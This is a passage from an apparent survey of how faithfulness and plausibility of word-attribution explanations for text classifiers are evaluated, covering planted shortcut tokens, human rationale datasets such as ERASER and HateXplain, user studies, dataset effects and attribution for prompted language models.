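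A method can score well on precision and still rank one token of a pair far down its list. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb, LIME had a precision of 0.77 on BERT, but a reader would have had to go down to rank 97 on average to find both tokens, compared with rank 2 for the gradient norm. Someone who looked at only the first ten words of LIME's list would often have seen only one of the two tokens.

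These results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may not repeat in another run. The gap between the norm and the mean on BERT is too large and consistent for that to be a concern.

The norm's success on BERT also seems to conflict with its failure on hybrid documents. Besides the different networks, a likely reason is that a hybrid newsgroup document contains strong words for several topics, and the norm doesn't distinguish words for the predicted class from words against it. In the planted texts, the clue overrides everything else, so missing this distinction does little harm.

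### Actor names as shortcuts

Invented tokens are easy to spot, and 20% extra data exposes the model to them many times. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a subtler clue in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They shortened IMDb reviews to two sentences and inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, to classify the reviews.

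One check of whether GPT-2 used the actors' names was to replace the original actor in each test review with the actor linked to the opposite label. When each name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the swap reduced accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. At 1%, GPT-2 predicted the label linked to the new name almost every time. At 0.01% and 0.03%, the swap had almost no effect, so an explanation that gives the name no importance would be correct at those rates.

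They also studied how GPT-2 processes the names and found that a few attention heads in the last layers focus on them and push the output toward a label. From this they built Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which scores token $i$ as

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{h} A^{h}_{i}\; \text{LD}\bigl(x_i W^{h}\bigr)$$

The sum covers only heads $h$ with a strong effect on the label. $A^h_i$ is the attention weight from the last position to token $i$, and $x_i W^h$ is what the head would copy from that token. LD is the difference that $x_i W^h$ makes between the logits of the two labels.

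Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the actor linked to negative reviews and once with a random name. A good method should score the shortcut name higher. This comparison is fairer than checking whether the name ranks first, because a method gains nothing from scoring all names highly. They used two measures:

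- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one.
- Cohen's $d$ is the gap between the two average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation. A larger gap makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging names.

HTA and LIME separated the names better than integrated gradients did. HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, but HTA had the larger Cohen's $d$. HTA is also much faster because it needs only one forward pass.

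HTA had an advantage because its designers built it after seeing how GPT-2 handles these same names. Separately, they found that switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from about 30 points to 6. This supports the choice of heads but doesn't show that every token score is right. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that HTA could highlight a full stop instead of the words that mattered. For the rating "4/10", HTA gives "10" a higher score than "4", because GPT-2 can interpret the rating only after reading both numbers.

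The check is also weaker than the one for invented tokens. At a frequency of 0.3%, GPT-2 still classified over half of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name. It relied on the name more in some reviews than in others, so even a perfectly faithful method might not separate all the scores.

### From planted clues to ordinary evidence

A single decisive token is easier to find than evidence spread over a whole review. Ordinary reviews also often contain words that provide interchangeable evidence, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the three-word classifier. The planted rules mostly lack this redundancy, because neither token of a pair can replace the other.

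Zhou and colleagues tested a more scattered clue. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so any one article identified the label. A BiLSTM with attention reached more than 97% accuracy, but across 11 training runs only 10.3% of its attention fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Attention failed as an explanation here, although the hidden states at other positions may have carried information about nearby articles. Zhou and colleagues didn't try LIME or the gradient methods on these texts, so it remains open whether those methods handle scattered clues better.

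Bastings and colleagues defend their focus on shortcuts of one or two tokens because these are a common failure of real classifiers. They add that people could hardly recognise a more abstract rule from a dozen highlighted words. Even for an ordered pair, a perfect explanation highlights both tokens but doesn't show that their order matters. Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because it provides controlled evidence of what a model relies on, which human rationales can't provide.

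Neither team recommends its best-performing method for every case. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm only for BERT and simple combinations of tokens, and suggest repeating the protocol for other shortcuts and networks. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to try their explanation methods on a model certain to use a known clue before they analyse the real one. The developer still has to guess what kind of clue the real classifier may have learned. This guess matters because a method can perform differently on different kinds of clue. With the LSTM on IMDb, gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision was only 0.35 when the token needed a second one for context.

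## Comparisons with human annotations and user judgements

Planted tokens provide a known answer only for clues that researchers invent. For ordinary texts, many researchers measure plausibility by comparing explanations with rationales, the words that people marked as reasons for a label. Others ask people to use or rate the explanations.

### How annotators mark rationales

The best-known rationales for film reviews come from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). They were collected to train better classifiers, not to test explanations. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews whose labels were already known, highlighting words and phrases that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it. The guidelines told annotators not to mark everything and allowed them to skim plot summaries. Some good reasons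 may therefore be unmarked, and an explanation method that highlights them will get a lower score.

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted words that could justify it, on average about 5.5 of 23 tokens. Normal posts have no highlighted words, so researchers can't use the dataset to test explanations of false alarms, where a moderator may need an explanation most.

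For e-SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed annotators two sentences and the correct label. The annotators highlighted the essential words and then wrote an explanation using them. One person annotated each training pair, and three annotated each validation and test pair. The rules depended on the label:

- For entailment, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence.
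- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence.

A faithful explanation of a neutral prediction may well give high scores to words in the first sentence, since the classifier has to compare the two sentences. The comparison with human annotations counts all of those words as errors because of a rule, not because an annotator thought them irrelevant.

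### Token F1, overlap F1 and the precision-recall curve

Suppose an annotator marks "superb" and "great music" in the review "Superb, moving film with great music". Explanation A from earlier ranks the words "superb", "moving", "great", "music", "film", "with". The three usual measures work as follows:

1. **Token F1** compares the top $k$ words with the marked words. Precision $P$ is the share of selected words that the annotator marked, recall $R$ is the share of marked words that the method selected, and F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. With $k=3$, the method selects "superb", "moving" and "great". Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67.
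2. **Overlap F1**, usually called IOU F1, compares whole phrases. The overlap of two phrases is the Jaccard index of their tokens. A selected phrase counts as a match if its overlap with a marked phrase exceeds 0.5. Ignoring the comma, "superb, moving" has an overlap of exactly 0.5 with "superb", and so does "great" with "great music". Neither counts, so F1 is 0.
3. **The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** uses the whole ranking, so it needs no $k$. One common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each marked word. The marked words rank first, third and fourth, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81.

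Small changes to the rules can change the score substantially in this example. If an overlap of exactly 0.5 counted as a match, overlap F1 would rise from 0 to 1. With $k=4$ and the original rule, it would be 0.5. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) lists dependence on fixed thresholds and disregard for graded importance as weaknesses of both F1 measures.

AUPRC also depends on how much of the text the annotator marked. For long texts, random scores get an AUPRC close to the share of marked words. For this six-word review, they would average about 0.65, which makes 0.81 much less impressive. Explanation C, which reverses the order of A's top three words, gets the same result as A on all three measures.

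### What ERASER collected and found

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven existing datasets with rationales into one format. Besides the film reviews and e-SNLI, the datasets contain reports of clinical trials (Evidence Inference), yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), claims to verify (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and common-sense questions (CoS-E). Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the clinical reports.

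Paid annotators also marked all the evidence in some of the test texts, with two of them covering 200 film reviews. In a sample of 50 reviews with exhaustive rationales, 19% of the tokens were marked, compared with 7–9% under the original guidelines. A method tested against the original rationales can therefore score lower for highlighting evidence that a more thorough annotator would accept.

The baseline experiments compared attention, plain gradients and LIME on a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM. The table shows AUPRC before the slash and average comprehensiveness after it, and higher is better for both.

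| Dataset | Random scores | Attention | Plain gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| MultiRC | 0.19 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| CoS-E | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.59 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.22 |
| FEVER | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| e-SNLI | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.44 |

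On the first three datasets, the two measures rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. On the other two, both measures rank LIME first. The table shows that a researcher can't use one measure in place of the other. It doesn't prove that attention is the least faithful method, because deletion tests favour LIME to some extent.

Tied scores probably explain why attention appears to do far better on the two datasets with the longest texts, where DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler network without BERT. On the clinical reports, attention had an AUPRC of 0.506, against 0.014 for random scores. If every word has the same score and the software joins the two ends of the curve with a straight line, the area is $(1+p)/2$, where $p$ is the share of words that annotators marked. For $p = 0.014$, the area is 0.507. Deleting the words with the most attention also had practically no effect on the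 prediction.

### Disagreement among annotators

People don't agree on rationales, which limits how well any explanation can match human rationales. In a small study by Zaidan and colleagues, four annotators marked between 5 and 11 passages per review on average. Depending on the pair, 40% to 80% of one annotator's passages overlapped at least partly with the other's. Two annotators sometimes used the same passage to support opposite labels, as with a sentence saying that a film comes together despite "its numerous flaws".

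Suppose a second annotator of the toy review marks only "superb" and "moving". No selection of words can match both annotators perfectly. The highest possible average token F1 for this review is 0.76, which comes from selecting all four words that either annotator marked.

Merging the annotations before the comparison only hides the disagreement. The union of the two rationales has four words, and their intersection has only "superb". Explanation A's top three words have a token F1 of 0.86 against the union and 0.50 against the intersection. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the union for HateXplain and reports the highest token F1, 0.60, for attention, followed by integrated gradients. Mathew and colleagues found 0.50 for attention in BERT, but the two values are comparable only if the rationales and the rule for selecting words are the same.

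DeYoung and colleagues measured how well individual annotators match the majority. Mean token F1 was 0.80 for film reviews and e-SNLI and 0.62 for BoolQ. For CoS-E, members of the team marked a sample of texts and compared their markings with the existing rationales, which gave 0.65. These values are useful reference points, although those based on a majority are somewhat too high because the majority includes the annotator being scored. An explanation method could also match the majority better than a typical person does, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks.

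Wrong labels are a further problem, since a rationale justifies the label the annotators chose. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers checked 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier had apparently misclassified. They considered 335 of them problematic, for example because a post labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. They looked only at disagreements with the classifier, so the share of bad labels in the whole dataset is probably much lower.

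### A biased classifier with a correct explanation

Even if all annotators agreed, their rationales would explain why a text deserves its label, not why a classifier predicted it. If the classifier relies on something else, a faithful explanation should match the rationales poorly. Camburu and colleagues cite a network that was given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair and still predicted 67% of the labels correctly. It could use words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which are common in contradictions. A faithful explanation of that network can't highlight anything in the first sentence, although annotators had to mark at least one word there for every contradiction.

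Words that annotators did not mark can also be legitimate evidence. When Zaidan and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews without the marked passages, accuracy fell, but the remaining text still helped the classifiers learn. A good classifier may therefore use both marked and unmarked text.

HateXplain provides a direct example of plausibility rising without faithfulness. Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention, and then trained it again with a penalty for attention weights that differed from the human rationales. They evaluated both networks with attention and with LIME:

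| Explanation | AUPRC, ordinary training | AUPRC, trained on rationales | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| LIME | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.308 | 0.343 |

The attention weights became much more like the annotators' highlights, but deleting the words with the most attention affected the prediction no more than before. LIME's explanations changed only slightly, which suggests that the network's use of words hadn't changed much. The effect was different in BERT, where the same training made attention less plausible, with AUPRC falling from 0.778 to 0.626.

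Some researchers still treat a match with rationales as evidence about the classifier. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, call this match "explanation fidelity". Their variant of LIME uses a language model to replace words instead of deleting them, so the altered texts stay fluent. They tested it on 150 texts that BERT had classified correctly: film-review sentences from SST-2, hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain, and ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores, to measure how well the method separated marked from unmarked words.

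| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

They blame LIME's results on the broken sentences that deletion produces. But noise from broken sentences should push LIME's score on CoLA toward 0.5, not down to 0.255. Reversing the sign of every LIME score there would give 0.745, better than any method in the table. A mistake about which class LIME was explaining would fit this pattern. If LIME always explained the class "grammatical", its scores for the ungrammatical sentences would have the wrong sign. The same mistake would produce a score near 0.5 on SST-2, which had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences.

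Comparisons with human rationales are better suited to testing the classifier than the explanation method. If there is other evidence that an explanation method is faithful, a poor match suggests that the classifier relies on the wrong words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives the example of classifiers that are supposed to recognise arguments but overfit to the vocabulary of particular topics.

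### Four methods on misogyny classifiers

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, looked for such errors in two BERT classifiers that labelled tweets as misogynous or not, one in English (macro F1 of 69%) and the other in Italian (80%). They compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), which removes a word and averages the effect over different versions of the surrounding words.

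The English classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of that class by 0.48, while deleting any other word changed it by about 0.01 at most. SHAP and SOC gave "woman" by far their highest scores, 0.78 and 0.52. Plain gradients gave almost equal scores to "smart" and "woman", and integrated gradients gave "woman" a negative score. SHAP and SOC correctly explained a biased classifier. An annotator would have marked nothing, since the sentence isn't misogynous, so their explanations would not count as correct in a comparison with human rationales.

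When a misogyny classifier wrongly flagged a tweet insulting a man, SHAP and SOC attributed the error to a vulgar word. Attanasio and colleagues checked all the test tweets containing that word. The classifier wrongly flagged 93% of the non-misogynous ones, compared with 49% of all non-misogynous tweets in the test set. This check is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a judgement that it looks reasonable.

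They recommend SHAP and SOC as both plausible and faithful, but give little evidence for this. They judged plausibility themselves from a handful of examples and give no average scores. They tested faithfulness by deleting one word at a time, which favours methods that remove words. The poor results for integrated gradients may be due to the baseline. For "You are a smart woman", the word scores add up to a negative number, so unless the special tokens make up the difference, the classifier must have scored the baseline as more misogynous than the sentence.

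An Italian example shows the limits of the deletion test. The text began with a two-word vulgar exclamation that isn't aimed at women, and the classifier gave it a 0.03 probability of misogyny. Deleting either word of the exclamation raised the probability by at least 0.80, but SHAP gave the first word −0.69 and the second only −0.01. Both results can be right, because the second word is an insult to women when it stands alone. It can therefore raise the probability when the first word is absent and lower it when the first word is present, and Shapley values average over both cases.

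### Explanations that people have to use

The usual defence of plausibility is that explanations have to be useful to people. Mihaila and colleagues argue that explanations in content moderation mainly serve to justify flagging a post. A moderator deciding about the post needs to see the offending words, and a list of punctuation marks would not help, even if it were faithful.

This is a good reason to prefer the more readable of two faithful explanations, but not to accept an unfaithful one, which could make a false alarm look justified. If the moderator only needs help finding the offensive passage, a model trained directly on human rationales can do that without being presented as an explanation of the classifier. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) recommends evaluating plausibility and faithfulness separately.

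Rationales also can't show whether an explanation helps users. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, combined automatic measures with a user study. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine that labelled IMDb reviews as positive or negative with 86% accuracy. They report that explanations based on word scores had higher fidelity than those based on rules. With 10,000 words as features, a logistic regression reproduced 99% of the classifier's predictions and a decision tree reproduced 76%. But logistic regression is itself a linear model, so it was almost certain to imitate a linear classifier well. The result concerns global surrogates and is weak evidence of how LIME or SHAP perform on a neural network.

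For the user study, they recruited 42 people online who were fluent in English and had at least finished secondary school. The survey took 13 minutes on average and had three parts:

1. Participants classified eight reviews as positive or negative, four with an explanation and four without. Each of the four explanations came from a different method.
2. They saw all four kinds of explanation for another review and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 5.
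3. For a final review, they chose the explanation they trusted most and said why.

| Explanation | Type | Mean satisfaction | Most trusted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | global word scores | 3.04 | 27 of 39 |
| Decision tree | global rules | 2.96 | 9 of 39 |
| Anchors | rules for similar texts | 2.62 | 1 of 39 |
| LIME | local word scores | 2.55 | 2 of 39 |

Global explanations thus scored about 0.4 points higher in satisfaction, though even the best average was only at the middle of the scale. Of the 39 valid answers about trust, 36 favoured a global explanation. Participants explained their trust by saying, for example, that the words were "really related to the movie", which is a judgement of plausibility. The practitioners interviewed by Krishna and colleagues also relied on intuition.

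Cesarini and colleagues call the global explanations less practical because they did less to speed up classification. Response times fell most clearly with rules, and anchors did best. Word scores generally lengthened response times, although LIME lowered the third quartile and, before averaging, the median. The size of these effects is unclear because the results are plots without numerical differences or significance tests. The question with anchors is the last of eight in the published survey form, so practice could explain part of the gain if participants saw the questions in that order.

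Cesarini and colleagues don't report accuracy, and speed alone is a weak measure of usefulness because a misleading explanation can also produce a quick answer. A stronger test would include misclassified reviews and count how often each explanation helps people notice the mistake. It would also need several local methods, because LIME was the only method in this study that scored the words of a single text.

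## Datasets and classifiers, and their effect on the results

Most experiments with local explanations reuse about a dozen public datasets. These datasets differ in so many ways that a result from one may not hold on another, and when results differ, it is hard to tell why.

### The recurring datasets

Lengths in the table are approximate because tokenizers count differently.

| Dataset | Size | Typical length | Classes | Balance | Human rationales |
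|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 9,613 sentences | 19 words | 2 | nearly even | for small subsets |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 50,000 | 230 words | 2 | even | no standard set |
| AG News | 127,600 | 40 words | 4 | even | no standard set |
| SNLI | 570,000 pairs | 20 words per pair | 3 | nearly even | yes (e-SNLI) |
| MNLI | 433,000 pairs | 30 words per pair | 3 | nearly even | no standard set |
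| Quora question pairs | 404,000 pairs | 22 words per pair | 2 | 37% duplicates | no standard set |
| SMS spam | 5,574 | 16 words | 2 | 13% spam | no standard set |
| YouTube spam | 1,956 | 15 words | 2 | about even | no standard set |
| TREC questions | 5,952 | 10 words | 6 | uneven, smallest class under 2% | no standard set |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 35,108 tweets | 20 words | 11 labels, several per tweet | uneven | no standard set |
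| HateXplain | 20,148 posts | 23 tokens | 3 | 41% normal, 31% hateful, 28% offensive | for hateful and offensive posts |

The same dataset name can refer to different versions of the data. The most widely used version of SST-2 adds phrases taken from the training sentences, which brings the training set to about 67,000 items. Many of these are fragments such as "moving film", so texts with missing words are less unusual for a classifier trained on this version than for one trained on whole IMDb reviews. This could affect the results of both LIME and deletion tests, since both run the classifier on texts with words removed.

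Procedures for collecting rationales also differ. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, used two sets of rationales for SST-2. For 263 sentences, about eight people each chose a label and then marked their reasons. For another 250, two annotators with linguistic training were given the correct label and marked the words that supported it.

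The labels for the moral tweets depend on how the annotations are combined. According to *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), each tweet has between three and eight annotations. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) counts only 34,987 unique tweets in the released corpus. It describes a tweet that one annotator labelled "care" and "fairness" and two others labelled "harm". A majority vote keeps only "harm", while accepting every annotator's labels keeps all three labels. *Mformer* merges "care" and "harm" into one category, so all three annotators count as having chosen it. Each rule creates a different classification task with a different class balance.

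### Properties that can alter a comparison

Longer texts make sampling methods less stable. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) reran Kernel SHAP on BERT with different random seeds. The rankings agreed less as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that word scores also changed more for longer sentences when the classifier was retrained.

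But length doesn't always have this effect. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random initial values of the layers above the encoder. They compared the top 25% of tokens for texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction. For BERT and Kernel SHAP, the average Jaccard index was 0.68 on IMDb reviews and 0.63 on the much shorter SST-2 sentences.

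When a classifier compares two texts, explanation methods can disagree about a word that appears in both, a problem that is rare with short single texts. For example, the questions "How do I learn Python?" and "What is the best way to learn Python?" match. Deleting "Python" from one question breaks the match, so leave-one-out can give the word a high score. The original version of LIME removes both occurrences together, and the remaining questions still match, so "Python" may score near zero.

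Explanation methods differ less when a single word decides the label. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) built ten-word sentences whose class depended only on whether they contained "John" or "James". They used LRP to explain 80 sentences for each of 100 equally accurate RoBERTa models, and each explanation's correlation with the average of the others was close to 1. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7.

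This result also shows how class imbalance could matter. Most SMS messages are legitimate, and they may be identifiable mainly by the absence of spam words. "Non-moral" tweets and "normal" posts in HateXplain are similar. An average over all texts in such a dataset may mainly describe explanations of texts that have no marker words. Separate averages for each class would show whether this is so.

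Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, check for reliance on single words by comparing their classifier's accuracy with that of a logistic regression whose only input is which words occur. If the two accuracies are about equal, single words are enough for the task, although the network may still use combinations.

Accuracy affects which texts enter a comparison. Brandl and Eberle explained only correct predictions. On SST-2 this kept nearly every sentence, but on their hardest task some models had a macro F1 below 0.4, so the texts explained for them were probably easier than the dataset as a whole. Classifiers with similar accuracy can also differ in how stable their explanations are. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa classified 95% of IMDb reviews correctly and DistilBERT 93%, but the overlap between the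 integrated gradients explanations of two trained copies was 0.36 for RoBERTa and 0.82 for DistilBERT.

### Why a difference between datasets rarely isolates a cause

Zafar and colleagues also counted how many tokens they had to replace, starting with the highest-scoring, before BERT's prediction changed. On financial headlines, they had to replace 60% of the tokens when using Kernel SHAP's scores and 72% when using random scores. On IMDb, they had to replace 10% and 58%, a gap four times as large. IMDb reviews are much longer than the headlines and have two classes instead of three, and BERT was more accurate on them (92% against 83%). Any of these differences could explain the larger gap.

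Loncour and colleagues had the same problem when they moved from artificial sentences to real tasks. They compared English abstracts on astrophysics and mathematics with French press articles labelled as information or opinion. The stability of the explanations differed significantly between the two tasks, and they suggest this is because the abstracts have a more distinctive vocabulary. They concede that length (148 tokens on average against 339) and language could also play a role. They also used different encoders, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French.

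Neely and colleagues found a gap between film reviews and sentence pairs, but it has the same weakness. Any contrast between the spam messages and moral tweets that Agiollo and colleagues used also has this weakness.

Asking several questions about one collection of texts allows a better comparison. Brandl and Eberle prompted four language models to find signs of forced labour in news articles and to mark the words that justified each answer. They compared these words with human rationales using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.12–0.17 for abuse of vulnerability but 0.27–0.41 for physical and sexual violence. Article length is unlikely to explain the gap, since both sets of articles come from the same collection. Brandl and Eberle suggest that violence has clearer keywords, though the models were also more accurate on that question.

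### Changing one property at a time

A stronger design would start with one set of texts and change a single property. With IMDb reviews, researchers could make the following five comparisons:

1. **Length:** Use the original reviews, then the same reviews with added sentences that hardly change the classifier's output.
2. **One text or a pair:** Show the classifier the same two reviews in both conditions. The label is either the sentiment of the first review or whether both have the same sentiment.
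3. **Single words:** Plant one token that decides the label, or two tokens whose order decides it.
4. **Imbalance:** Train on equal classes or on a 90:10 split, with the same total number of reviews, and explain the same test reviews.
5. **Accuracy:** Train on the correct labels or flip 20% of them at random.

Within each comparison, the network and the settings of the explanation methods stay the same. With ten training seeds per condition, the comparisons require 100 models per architecture, half the number that Loncour and colleagues trained for each task. Crossing all five properties to test how they interact would require 32 conditions and 320 models.

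Some changes would still affect more than one property. For example, flipping labels makes a classifier less confident as well as less accurate, so researchers would need to report confidence and accuracy for every condition.

### Texts, training seeds and repeated runs

The number of explained texts varies enormously. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) examines one response to each of seven prompts from eight models, while Krishna and colleagues explained thousands of news items. More texts reduce only one source of uncertainty. If agreement varies between texts with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and between training seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of an average over $n$ texts and $m$ seeds is about

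$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}}$$

If $\sigma_t$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_s$ is 0.05, the standard error with 500 texts and three seeds is 0.032. Explaining 2,000 texts lowers it only to 0.030, whereas training with 12 seeds lowers it to 0.020.

Explanations vary considerably with the classifier's training seed. Across four datasets and four encoders, Zafar and colleagues found that the explanations from two copies trained with different seeds had an average overlap of 0.56 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for Kernel SHAP and 0.68 for plain gradients. Random rankings would give about 0.14. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores should convey the uncertainty of the training process, but they consider how to express it an open question.

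Sampling methods vary even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues explained 500 texts from each of two datasets with five random seeds. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between runs and the number of top-five tokens that two runs share:

| Kernel SHAP samples | Yelp: correlation | Yelp: shared of top 5 | MNLI: correlation | MNLI: shared of top 5 | Seconds per Yelp review |
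|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 123 |

These values limit how well Kernel SHAP can agree with anything else. If we take the correlation of 0.16 between runs as its reliability, even the exact Shapley values would correlate at only about $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$ with a single run of 200 samples.

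Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens leaves fewer features to sample, but it doesn't always make explanations more consistent between repeated runs. In *More Than Words* (2021), the top sentences for BERT on IMDb overlapped more between runs than the top tokens did, by a median of 20 percentage points. On a dataset called Wiki, the top sentences overlapped 25 points less than the top tokens.

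Supporting a claim about text classification in general also requires enough datasets. If one method beats another on all five datasets in a study, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.06$, however many texts each dataset contains. Making many comparisons in one paper raises the risk of false positives. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested 15 correlations between attribution scores for a model's internal features and the measured effects of changing those features. Only six remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

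### Word scores for prompted language models

Most of these comparisons use encoder models with a trained classification layer. In 2026, many people classify texts by prompting a large language model instead. The prompt contains an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?", the text and sometimes a few labelled examples. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a natural quantity to explain is

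$$f = \log p(\text{"positive"} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{"negative"} \mid \text{prompt})$$

This equals the difference between the two label words' logits, so gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all apply. For answers of several tokens, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The sum can include tokens unrelated to the choice of label, such as an introductory phrase.

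The instruction also consists of tokens, and the researcher has to decide whether to count them as features. Suppose the output is 0.6 if the prompt contains both the instruction and "superb", plus 0.4 if it contains "short". If the instruction always stays in place, the Shapley values are 0.6 for "superb" and 0.4 for "short". If the instruction can also be removed, the 0.6 is split equally between it and "superb", so "superb" falls to 0.3 and ranks below "short". Dropping the instruction's score afterwards doesn't restore the original order.

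When applied to real models, explanation methods can assign much of the importance to formatting. Brandl and Eberle applied LRP and gradient × input to prompted models and found that both often gave the highest scores to the special token that opens the prompt. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting tokens before comparing explanations.

Computation is a bigger problem for prompted models than for encoders. Using LIME to explain 1,000 reviews, with 1,000 variants of each, takes a million model calls, and every call repeats the instruction.

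Closed models can be explained only with methods that need nothing but outputs, and the outputs are often incomplete because users see only the most likely tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values with GPT and open models, reads the probabilities of the labels 0 and 1 from the top 20 tokens. If the opposite label isn't among them, it sets the chosen label's probability to 1. That works for classification, but an attribution method needs to measure small changes. If the opposite label stays outside the top 20 for every altered text, all words get a score of zero, even if deleting one of them made that label ten times as likely.

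### Attribution methods on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared eight attribution methods against random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were SST-2, IMDb, yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and two kinds of text generation. For the classification tasks, they measured how the prediction of the label word changed.

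Soft deletion depends on the scale of the scores, so methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then had better soft sufficiency than every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan designed.

Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

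$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The test was repeated for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and the area under the curve was calculated. Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. No method was consistently best on sufficiency.

The averages depend heavily on one dataset, BoolQ. For one of the two models, comprehensiveness ranged from 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ but did not exceed 0.82 on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth place for that model. On SST-2, random scores had better comprehensiveness than all eight methods for one model and seven of the eight for the other. This result may be due as much to the test as to the methods, since both models received prompts with many token embeddings set to zero.

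### Attributions compared with self-explanations

A language model can also explain its own answer, for example by listing important words. Such self-explanations take almost no extra computation. When Brandl and Eberle masked the words listed in them, the probability of the correct label fell more steeply than when they masked words chosen by LRP or gradient × input, especially for the first 5–10% of tokens. LRP did better than gradient × input.

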